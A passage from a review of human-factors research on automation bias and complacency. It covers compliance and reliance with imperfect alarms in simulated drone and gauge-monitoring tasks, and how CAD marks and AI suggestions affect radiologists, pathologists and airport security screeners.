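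Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, develops a general account from these findings. Manzey and colleagues summarise it as saying that complacency and at least most automation bias come from how an aid changes people's attention. Either checking too little or checking inattentively can cause both omission and commission errors. Only discounting contradictory information would then be specific to commission errors, and it was rare.

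For commission errors, the Berlin data support this fairly well. Ten of the 11 errors in the recall experiment involved too little checking or checking without awareness. Students made fewer commission errors after they encountered a wrong diagnosis and when they were short of sleep, both of which also made them check more. The review's abstract also states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This claim is too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", since a single wrong diagnosis early in the session cut commission errors by about three quarters. It is closer to the truth for warnings, which every student in these experiments received.

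The evidence is weaker for omission errors. Students made fewer of them after experiencing missed alarms, and they also checked more while AFIRA was silent, but the amount of checking explained little of the improvement. Inattentive looking could explain the rest. So could a student seeing a tank level fall and assuming that AFIRA would have raised an alarm if it mattered, like the mammogram reader who drops a recall. The click log can't distinguish between these explanations, and the Berlin group tested recall only after wrong diagnoses. A study could stop the simulation after a silent failure and ask students what the tank level had been. Their answers would show whether those who missed the failure had not taken in the reading or had read it and waited for the alarm.

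## False alarms, missed alarms and missing advice

Students in the Berlin experiments who had experienced missed alarms changed what they did while the aid was silent, but not how they checked its diagnoses. Researchers have used simpler alarms to look for the same separation between these behaviors, making the alarms fail often and varying whether they miss events or go off falsely.

### Thresholds, compliance and reliance

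An alarm turns an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no. A smoke detector, for example, usually registers more particles during a fire than at other times, but burnt toast can produce more particles than a small fire does. The designer has to choose a threshold above which the alarm sounds.

Signal detection theory describes how this choice trades missed fires against false alarms. Suppose sensor readings with and without a fire follow bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages misses 16% of fires and gives a false alarm on 16% of the occasions without one. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation cuts the misses to 7% but raises the false alarms to 31%. Raising it by the same amount does the reverse, so reducing both errors requires a better sensor.

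The theory applies equally to the person watching the gauges. If H is the share of real failures the person responds to, and F is the share of normal occasions on which they respond needlessly, their sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells failures from normal readings, and it is distinct from their readiness to respond. A person who starts to demand stronger evidence before acting will respond less often to failures and to normal readings alike, with no change in d′. Someone who reads the gauge carelessly has a lower d′.

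If people learn separately how often an alarm's alerts are right and how often its silences are, false alarms should reduce compliance (acting on an alert) without affecting reliance (taking no action during silence), and misses should reduce reliance without affecting compliance.

Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance leads to omission errors, but people can also comply too little. Someone who has heard many false alarms may ignore a true one. This is neither a commission error nor an omission error as defined here, because the aid did flag the event. Alarm researchers call this response the "cry wolf" effect, and it is much of what their experiments measure.

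### Simulated drone flights

Early tests used a simulated drone. In Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), participants flew it along a route, searched the ground for targets and monitored four gauges. An alarm sounded when a gauge seemed to show a failure. Participants did worse at monitoring the gauges when the alarm gave false alarms, and worse at the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens described compliance and reliance as relatively independent.

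Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), from the same laboratory, added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They divided 39 student pilots among four groups. One had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right 60% of the time. One of the imperfect alarms made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. The pilots using these alarms knew which error would be more common.

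| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay between an alert and the first look, when busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Most of these results fit the prediction. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures watched the gauges more, but looked as promptly after an alert as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots with many false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then spent several more seconds examining the gauges before they responded.

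Busy pilots did worse with either flawed alarm than with no alarm. Pilots without an alarm knew they had to catch failures themselves.

One exception is that pilots whose alarm often gave false alarms but rarely missed a failure spent about twice as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots distrust the alarm in general. However, these pilots' alarm did miss one failure, so they had some reason to watch the gauges.

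### Thirty-two errors of one kind

The drone pilots encountered only three or four errors each, and the measures of their other tasks were coarse. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a stronger test, which they reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a single gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A student might have to work out that the needle showed 5,975 and that this was within 800 of a target of 5,500.

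Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range on 40 of them. One group had no aid, and a second had a voice alert that was always right. A third group heard the alert on all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth heard it on only eight of the 40 failures and on none of the normal trials. Dixon and colleagues told the students whether the aid was perfect and, if not, whether it would give false alarms or miss failures. The screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right.

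| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Time to respond to a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with a true alert | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a miss | – | – | – | 5% |
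| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

(The text by Dixon and colleagues gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, but also says that the perfect aid seemed to improve tracking, so it has probably swapped them.)

Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked worse than students with the perfect one, as they would if they were watching the gauge, but responded just as quickly when the alert sounded. False alarms seemed to affect both behaviours. They slowed students' responses to true alerts about fourfold, and students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worst of all, even before any alert had sounded. These students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the alert, because their aid never missed a failure and they knew which error it made.

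Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. This conclusion depends on treating tracking error as a measure of reliance, but tracking might have suffered for another reason. The alert sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and students then had to work out quickly whether it was true. Even someone who trusted the silence completely had reason to look at the gauge in advance.

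Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because students who had prepared should have responded faster than the other groups, and the false-alarm group responded more slowly. But the other groups with an aid could trust their alerts without checking, so the useful comparison is with how fast the false-alarm group would have responded without preparing, which nobody measured. Preparation can't be the whole explanation, though, since students without an aid had to watch the gauge all the time and still tracked better. The frequent alerts may have been distracting.

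On the more direct measure, false alarms didn't noticeably reduce reliance. Students accepted a correct silence 92% of the time with the false-alarm aid and 93% with the perfect one, although the 92% figure comes from only eight silent trials per student.

### Following an alarm that is often wrong

Following the aid's false alarms is a commission error, and failing to catch its misses is an omission error. Students followed 35% of false alarms but failed to catch only 5% of misses. As elsewhere, the two tests were not equally hard. After a miss, the gauge stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds, and a student needed to read it correctly only once in that time. After a false alarm, the student had to read the gauge correctly at once and could not take back a wrong response.

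Still, 35% is a lot for people who knew that the aid gave false alarms. A failure occurred on half of all trials, and on 56% of trials with an alert (40 of 72), so the alert gave them almost no information.

The sensitivity scores suggest that a steady tendency to side with the alarm doesn't by itself explain why students in the false-alarm group followed it. If they had read the gauge as well as the unaided students did, a tendency strong enough to make them follow 35% of false alarms would also have made them respond to more than 99% of true ones. They responded to only 93%, so they were also worse at telling true alarms from false ones.

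The numbers fit much better if students sometimes pressed the button without reading the gauge. If students in the false-alarm group skipped the gauge on 30% of alerts and read it as well as unaided students on the rest, they would follow about 35% of false alarms and 95% of true ones. This estimate assumes that unaided students made each kind of mistake roughly 6% of the time. Hurried reading could produce a similar result. So could reading the gauge properly but following the aid regardless on 30% of alerts, though it is hard to see why anyone would defer to an aid they knew was wrong nearly half the time.

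This calculation favours the attentional account for commission errors on this task. However, it uses group averages, and the gauge required so much mental arithmetic that careless reading may have been unusually common.

The experiment cannot show how false alarms affect omission errors or how misses affect commission errors. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students using it could not make an omission error, and students using the miss-prone aid could not make a commission error. The finding that "false alarms reduced reliance" therefore means that students paid more attention to the gauge, not that they caught more silent failures.

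### One kind of trust or two

If people have a single level of trust in an alarm, and compliance and reliance both rise with it, then any failure that lowers one should lower the other. If they trust alerts and silence separately, compliance and reliance can change independently. The asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues reported fits neither idea well, because a single level of trust doesn't explain why misses left compliance intact, and wholly separate kinds of trust don't explain why false alarms affected behaviour during silence.

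Dixon and colleagues cautioned that one dissociation like this isn't enough to reject a single process. For example, misses might lower trust slightly, but compliance might be too close to its maximum to show the drop.

Their agreement rates provide a better test. Students whose aid gave false alarms agreed with true alerts less often than students whose aid missed failures (93% against 100%), but they agreed with correct silences more often (92% against 82%). Both differences were statistically significant. A single level of trust can't explain both, because it would have to be lower in the false-alarm group to explain the first difference and higher to explain the second, so at least two factors must vary.

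Rice reported a more symmetrical pattern in 2009. Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons using an aid that was 55% to 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. This suggests that people form a separate expectation about each output, but that any failure also lowers their overall opinion of the aid.

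A general opinion of that kind can be rational. Someone who hears a smoke detector go off for no reason may suspect that the sensor is bad, and a bad sensor could miss a fire too. The inference is weaker if the person knows that the designer chose a low threshold, which leads to more false alarms but fewer misses.

If both failures affect people's general opinion of an aid, false alarms may affect it more because they interrupt people, while a miss can pass unnoticed. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two equally noticeable in a task where 68 participants monitored drones for collisions. Participants complied more with a miss-prone aid and relied more on a false-alarm-prone one, the same crossing pattern as in the agreement rates above. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with either aid.

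So people can report the same trust in two aids and use them quite differently. A questionnaire about trust in "the system" mixes two expectations that cause different errors. The comparison between two flawed aids doesn't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance somewhat, since both aids could have reduced it by different amounts.

Noticeability is probably only part of the explanation. In another task, 60 students looked for a digit in blurred images after seeing a red "target" cue or a green "no target" cue, and learned after every decision whether they had been right. When 95% of the red cues were correct, students became more willing to answer "no target" after a green cue. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, the green cue had no clear effect, though it was right 90% of the time in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not significantly change how students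 responded to the red ones.

People may also be more afraid of missing something than of acting needlessly, so that any doubt about an aid makes them stop relying on its silence. Results from Gérard and Manzey in 2010 seem to support this. Compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of alerts that were true dropped from 90% to 70%, while reliance fell by as much when the share of silences that were safe dropped only from 98% to 93%. But the error rates rose by similar factors. Wrong alerts tripled from 10% to 30% of all alerts, and unsafe silences rose three-and-a-half-fold from 2% to 7% of all silences. Participants may have been responding to the relative increase in errors, without any special fear of misses.

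Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested whether people agree more with an aid that raises alarms as readily as they do, and found no such tendency. They used points to make participants in a baggage-screening task more or less willing to report a threat, and paired them with aids that erred towards either false alarms or misses.

Other evidence suggests that people form separate expectations about alerts and silences, with little spillover between them. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined earlier experiments and found that the more often alerts were true, the more often people followed them without checking (a slope of 0.74). Likewise, the more often silences were safe, the more often people accepted them without checking (0.89). People checked more as either output became less accurate. In Schuler's own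 experiment, with five groups of 25 participants and feedback after every trial, people adjusted their responses to alerts and to silences independently.

The analysis of earlier experiments related each behaviour only to its own predictor, so it could not have detected any effect of false alarms on reliance. It does show that how much people check depends on accuracy in both cases. People appear to learn when a high v or s in the formulas is worth the effort. Since a single learning process can produce this pattern, evidence of two kinds of trust isn't evidence that the two errors have different psychological causes.

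Manipulations that don't change the aid's accuracy are more informative about causes. McBride, Rogers and Fisk found in 2011 that people under higher workload complied more with the aid's alerts but did not rely more on its silence. The attentional account predicts an increase in both. The account may still fit this result if busy people skip the separate task of checking alerts, but already look so seldom during silence that they can't cut back much further. This explanation is a guess without a record of what people looked at.

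### The first failure of a perfect aid

By the end of the experiment with 32 errors, students had no reason to be surprised by the aid's mistakes, so the result shows how people adapt to an unreliable alarm. Automation bias, by contrast, concerns aids that have nearly always been right, so people don't expect them to fail and haven't adapted to it. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) argued that people respond particularly badly the first time automation fails, because the failure is totally unexpected.

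Experience with an imperfect aid doesn't necessarily make people wary, either. Schuler and Yang had 41 participants use one while also doing a tracking task, and both compliance and reliance increased during the session. Many participants ended up simply going along with the aid. That can make sense when attention is scarce, and performance scores also rose.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of first failure by an automated aid. Participants controlled a simulated process in which faults occurred. After several trials with an aid that diagnosed every fault correctly, one group received a wrong diagnosis and another received none. A control group worked without an aid. The failure was equally unexpected in the two aided groups, so, unlike in earlier comparisons, different expectations could not explain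 a difference in their performance.

When the aid was right, people diagnosed faster and more accurately, with less workload. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, they were much less accurate. When it gave no diagnosis, they took longer but were only modestly less accurate.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues followed the same method with 49 participants and AutoCAMS, the simulation the Berlin group used. Every participant first received correct diagnoses, then a wrong one, and finally none.

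| Advice | Share of repair attempts that were correct | Time the oxygen or nitrogen level was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 85 s |
| Wrong | 17% | 177 s |
| Missing | 66% | 130 s |

The 66% is a rough baseline for the commission errors. Most participants could diagnose a fault without help, so the wrong advice, and not just the difficulty of the task, must have caused many of the failed repairs. The baseline is probably too high because the missing advice always came last, when participants had more practice and had just seen the aid fail. They also took more diagnostic steps than before. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem in the earlier experiment by comparing separate groups.

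Accuracy with wrong advice was much lower than in the Berlin experiments, where between an eighth and three quarters of students followed the wrong diagnosis. One likely reason is that participants here had less training. They learned AutoCAMS from a slide presentation of 30 to 40 minutes and a five-minute practice run, whereas Bahner and colleagues trained their students for four hours before introducing the aid. People who aren't confident they can read the evidence have more reason to accept the aid's diagnosis.

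### A gap that people can see

Wickens and colleagues described the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency. But missing advice differs from a silent failure. In the experiment by Clegg and colleagues, a master alarm turned from green to red at every fault, including the one for which the aid gave no diagnosis, so participants knew that something had broken and could see that the aid wasn't helping. They took their first diagnostic step after about seven seconds, with no significant difference between correct, wrong and missing advice.

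The master alarm showed people when to look, which made s close to 1 in the formula for omission errors. They still had to diagnose the fault without help. Even people who are watching a system closely may do this badly, because they are out of practice or have lost track of the system.

The finding that wrong advice is worse than missing advice therefore doesn't mean that commission errors are more common than omission errors. Visibly missing advice is a much milder failure than the silent failures in the Berlin experiments, where both the alarm and the diagnosis were missing. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when their advice is less certain, which makes sense because a visible sign of uncertainty gives people a cue to work the problem out themselves.

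Research on alarms and research on diagnostic aids both seem to show that wrong prompts do more harm than missing ones, but for nearly opposite reasons. Repeated false alarms made pilots slow to act on true alerts, which means they gave the aid too little weight. An unexpected wrong diagnosis does harm because people accept it. Making people trust alerts more could reduce the first problem but would make the second worse.

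The study by Clegg and colleagues also contains a small piece of more direct evidence about causes, because the simulation recorded how many steps participants took to confirm a diagnosis. Participants who did the task at five in the afternoon took as many steps with a wrong diagnosis as with a correct one, so nothing they saw made them look further. Those who did it at five in the morning took more steps when the diagnosis was wrong, which suggests that at least some of them noticed something didn't fit.

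Clegg and colleagues write that this extra engagement served the morning group well, but that group's repairs were not significantly more accurate, and wrong advice had nearly the same effect at both times of day. Either the extra steps still fell short of a full check, or participants completed the check but couldn't tell what the readings meant, or they understood the readings and followed the aid anyway. Training was so brief that the second possibility is as plausible as the others. It differs from both inattention and deference, since a person can look carefully and be willing to overrule an aid but not know enough to see that it is wrong.

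## Readers of medical and security images

A radiologist looking for cancer on an X-ray must search the picture itself, with no gauge to consult, and the target may be anywhere in it or absent. Software that marks suspicious areas draws the reader's eyes to them, and an absence of marks can lead to a shorter search. Eye tracking can help show why someone missed a target. If the reader's eyes never reached a missed cancer, the search was incomplete. If they rested on it, the reader either failed to take it in, like some of the Berlin students, or judged it harmless.

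Images are also more ambiguous than gauges. A normal engine temperature is clear evidence against a fire warning, but a faint shadow on a mammogram may be inconclusive, so readers have more reason to give weight to the software's output.

### Cancers the software did not mark

A British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) found that the software's marks made no significant difference, on average, to how well 50 readers interpreted mammograms. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, put together films from 60 more patients to study what readers did when it failed. Thirty of these patients had cancer. The software had correctly marked the cancer in only ten of them, and the films of the other 20 had either no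 marks or marks only in the wrong places.

Alberdi and colleagues tried to hide how often the software now failed by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the trial and recruiting 20 of its readers. The software had missed about 30% of cancers in the trial, and now it missed two thirds. The readers recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues also showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers to find out whether the cancers were just hard to see.

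| Cancers the software missed | Detected by readers without CAD | Detected by readers with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| No marks on the films | 46% | 21% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |

The two groups saw identical films, but the readers were not well matched. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Random assignment was impossible because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. If radiologists are better at finding cancers, the mismatch favoured the group with CAD, so it can't explain why that group did worse.

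The gap between the groups was widest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation that one group detected fewer cancers because its radiologists were stricter about whom they recalled, since stricter radiologists should miss more cancers of every kind. It is not conclusive, because correctly marked cancers are probably easier to see, so both groups would miss fewer of them and the gap would be smaller anyway.

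The study found no clear commission effect, meaning false marks did not noticeably lead readers to recall more healthy patients. It was not a strong test of this effect, because Alberdi and colleagues were not interested in false marks and kept their frequency within the range of the earlier trial.

### A missing mark as evidence

The readers with CAD had not necessarily become complacent, since omission errors can have other causes. Alberdi and colleagues found that the effect could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the software. Readers also relied on it more when a cancer was hard to detect.

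The procedure is another reason for doubt. The researchers told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, which were on separate paper printouts. Readers who did this finished searching before they knew whether there were any marks, so a missing mark could change only how they judged features they had already seen. However, nobody recorded whether readers followed the instruction.

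Treating a missing mark as evidence can be rational, as in the earlier example of an aid with many false alerts. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the software marks 90% of cancers. Suppose also that it puts false marks on the films of 73% of women, whether or not they have cancer. The 73% matches the rate among healthy patients in the 2004 films, and the 90% is an earlier estimate of the software's detection rate.

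| Films | Women per 1,000 | Women with cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 731 | 5.8 | 0.8% |
| No marks | 269 | 0.16 | 0.06% |

A mark raises the chance of cancer only from 0.6% to 0.8%, while having no marks cuts it to a tenth. If the software missed 30% of cancers, as in the trial, having no marks would still cut the chance to less than a third. A reader who had learned these odds would largely ignore false marks but miss more unmarked cancers, which is the pattern in the 2004 study. That reader would have been wrong about the 2004 films only because the researchers had filled the set with films on which the software had failed.

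Alberdi told AuntMinnieEurope that readers were less likely to recall patients whose images had no marks, whether or not the patients had cancer. This fits the idea that readers took the absence of a mark as evidence of health. But a shorter search would have the same effect, because readers would find fewer cancers and fewer harmless features that looked suspicious.

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) avoided the problem of unmatched readers by returning to the original trial, in which the same 50 people had read every film with and without CAD. They reviewed 2,889 paper reports on 59 patients with cancer to find which areas each reader had considered suspicious. Readers were less likely to detect a cancerous area if the software had not marked it. This supports the 2004 omission result with a better comparison.

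The reanalysis also found a commission effect, in which false marks made readers more likely to classify a harmless area as cancer. Counting only which patients readers recalled would have missed some of these errors. Among the 45 patients whose cancers were not obvious to everyone, about 13.5% of recalls were based on a harmless feature instead of the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without it, so false marks affected how readers judged particular areas but did not increase the total number of recalls made for the wrong reason.

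The trial's average also masked opposite effects on different readers. An earlier analysis by the same group suggested that CAD helped less proficient readers detect relatively easy cancers but made highly proficient readers worse at detecting difficult ones.

### A mark in the wrong place

A misplaced mark on the films of a patient with cancer can cause a miss as well as a commission error. A reader who correctly dismisses the mark avoids a commission error, but may then stop searching and overlook the cancer. A reader who accepts the mark commits a commission error about that area but recalls a patient who does have cancer, which counts as a success in a study that counts patients.

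These lucky recalls may partly explain why misplaced marks reduced detection less than missing marks did in 2004. Another possible reason is that the unmarked cancers were harder to see. Readers without CAD found only 46% of them, so readers with CAD had more reason to look to the software for help.

A misplaced mark on a mammogram could make readers miss a cancer because it draws their attention elsewhere, or because they take the absence of a mark on the cancer as evidence that the tissue there is healthy. Airport security offers a way to separate these effects. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional screeners with software that put red frames around possible explosives in X-ray images of bags. The screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the software was not designed to detect, so the absence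 of a frame was not evidence that a bag contained neither.

The analysis covered 99 screeners in three groups, each of whom judged 534 bags. In every group, the software correctly framed 48 of 64 bombs and put 32 frames in the wrong place. The wrong frames were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split into 16 of each kind for the third. Huegli and colleagues had warned all the screeners that both kinds could occur.

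Screeners detected knives about eight percentage points less often when some of the wrong frames were on bags with weapons. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. The screeners recognised most of the wrong frames as wrong, so they generally avoided the commission error but still missed more knives. Discounting explains this poorly because the software had produced no output about knives for them to defer to, and the attentional account fits much better.

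It is less clear how the frames diverted attention. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may have stopped searching after dealing with the frame, but response times did not differ between the groups. Screeners may instead have spent the same time on each bag, but more of it on the frame and less on the rest of the image.

The group with both kinds of wrong frame had half as many misplaced frames on bags with weapons, yet it did no better at finding knives. If each misplaced frame had the same effect, this group's detection of knives should have fallen by about half as much. Huegli and colleagues propose that the group whose wrong frames always accompanied a weapon learned to treat them as a reason to keep looking. Chance differences between the groups could also have contributed.

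The effect was much larger in a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues describe. Students searched greyscale images of bags for knives with an aid that was supposed to detect them, and they missed most of the knives when the aid marked the wrong place. As in mammography, the absence of a mark was evidence that there was nothing to find there. But students differ from professional screeners, and colour makes weapons easier to see, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the meaning of the mark.

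### Where the readers looked

Unlike these experiments, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked readers' eye movements. Its ten readers worked in Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 patients' mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and placed false marks in another 14.

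| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detected cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Wrongly recalled healthy patients with false marks | 79% | 61% |

With the AI, the same readers made more omission errors but recalled fewer of the healthy patients it had marked. When the AI had missed a cancer, they made slightly fewer fixations per second (0.44, down from 0.47). When it had placed false marks, their fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports no such changes when the AI was right. The researchers interpreted these results as signs that readers searched less for cancers the AI missed and reviewed its false marks more quickly and superficially.

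The fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while detection of the missed cancers fell by almost half. Less looking overall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. These averages don't show whether readers looked at the cancers they missed.

Readers may also have become stricter about recalling patients. In the bell-curve model used for alarms, a stricter threshold that cut wrong recalls from 79% to 61% would also have cut detection of the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. Detection fell further, to 39%, so missing marks may also have contributed. With only ten readers and 14 patients of each kind, the extra drop could also be due to chance.

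The fall in wrong recalls doesn't rule out a commission effect. A threshold strict enough to explain the whole drop in detection would have reduced wrong recalls to about 49%, and false marks may then have pushed them back up to 61%. Testing this would require comparing healthy patients with and without false marks, but only six healthy patients in the set had none. Every reader also read the films without AI first, so some of the change could have come from seeing them a second time.

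The AI's scores may have helped readers to dismiss false marks. The AI marked any area that it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy patient's films with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on these films without AI, but only two did with it. The AI's marks count as wrong prompts, but a reader could reasonably take such low scores as reassurance.

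*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar tendency to recall fewer patients. With AI, the detection rate fell by 7%, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared rose by 28%, and the mean reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Either a stricter threshold for recall or a shorter search would produce these results.

Other eye-tracking research shows how AI can help by directing attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that with AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas containing lesions and were better overall at distinguishing patients with cancer from those without. Their total reading time did not change, so they spent less time on the rest of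 the image. In an example from AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, one reader's gaze covered 12.3% of the breast without AI and 9.2% with it. This narrower focus is useful when the AI marks the right areas, but it is a problem when the cancer is elsewhere.

The large losses in these experiments come from films that researchers selected because the software had failed on them. If an AI system missed 10% of cancers and readers' detection rate for those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, their detection rate across all cancers would fall by about three points. Gains on the other 90% could easily exceed that loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

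### Wrong categories

Experienced readers rejected many false marks in Taib's study, but radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) often followed incorrect suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks and what should happen next. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed that it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by level of experience.

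| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are larger than the harm from wrong suggestions alone because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, and so include any benefit from right suggestions. By contrast, the mammography studies with marks compared readers with and without the software.

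A 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane isolates the effect of wrong advice better, because some readers gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system whose recommendations the researchers had altered by one category in 30% of cases. Radiologists followed the altered recommendation 36.1% of the time when they saw it before giving their own answer, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards.

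Anchoring, or starting from the AI's answer, predicts a clearer benefit from making people commit to an answer first. The small difference between the two rates suggests that anchoring was not the main problem. A radiologist who changes a correct answer after seeing the AI's recommendation knows that the two disagree. The change therefore looks more like discounting than a failure to search the image, although deferring on a borderline case may be sensible. AuntMinnieEurope calls these changes "anchoring", but they don't fit the definition used here because the radiologists began with their own answers.

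Both rates roughly halved, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when radiologists were shown heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps may have given them something specific to check. But the heatmap sessions always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice, so practice may have helped too.

The format of the advice is probably one reason commission errors were weak with marks and strong with categories. A reader can inspect the area that a mark identifies, but a category is a conclusion about the whole image, and the reader may find no single feature that refutes it, especially if it is only one step from the correct category. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

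The readers' experience with the advice also differed. CAD put an average of about two marks on each patient's films, and most patients were healthy, so readers quickly learned to expect false marks. Dratsch's participants began with ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had good reason to give the suggestions more weight than readers gave CAD marks, even if the format had made no difference.

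Scoring could also widen the gap. A small change in how suspicious a mammogram seems may alter its BI-RADS category without changing the decision to recall the patient. This would count as an error if responses were scored by exact category, but not if they were scored by recall decision.

Marks can still cause strong commission effects when readers lack the knowledge to dismiss them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions. Some of the false marks were on normal variations in arteries that resemble aneurysms, so readers had to both look carefully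 at the marked area and know what distinguishes a harmless variation from an aneurysm.

Residents' explanations suggest that categories, too, influence people in more than one way. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents who changed a category after seeing AI output gave a fairly even mix of reasons, sometimes that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and sometimes that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only a resident's confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

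Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The flight task lacked this comparison. The result suggests that people may follow a machine's wrong advice without giving the machine more authority than they would give a colleague.

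### Pathologists and AI estimates

Numerical estimates let researchers measure how far people move towards an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model predicting the second estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44.

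A moderate adjustment can matter when the estimate is near a clinical threshold. The researchers used 25%, because some DNA tests need at least that proportion of tumour cells. Suppose the correct percentage and the expert's first estimate are both 20%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. Ignoring the model's constant term, the weights give a final estimate of about 29%, which wrongly puts the sample above the threshold.

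In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), experts moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, in line with the AI. In 29, they moved the other way, also in line with the AI. The AI still made their estimates more accurate on average, because many estimates improved without crossing the threshold.

The researchers interpreted the weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring. It may also reflect sensible averaging, since combining two imperfect estimates often gives a better answer than either alone. Some of it may not reflect the AI's influence. Experts who looked at the same image again without AI might also have moved closer to the truth, and so closer to any reasonably accurate AI estimate. A second unaided reading would have shown how much their estimates changed without AI.

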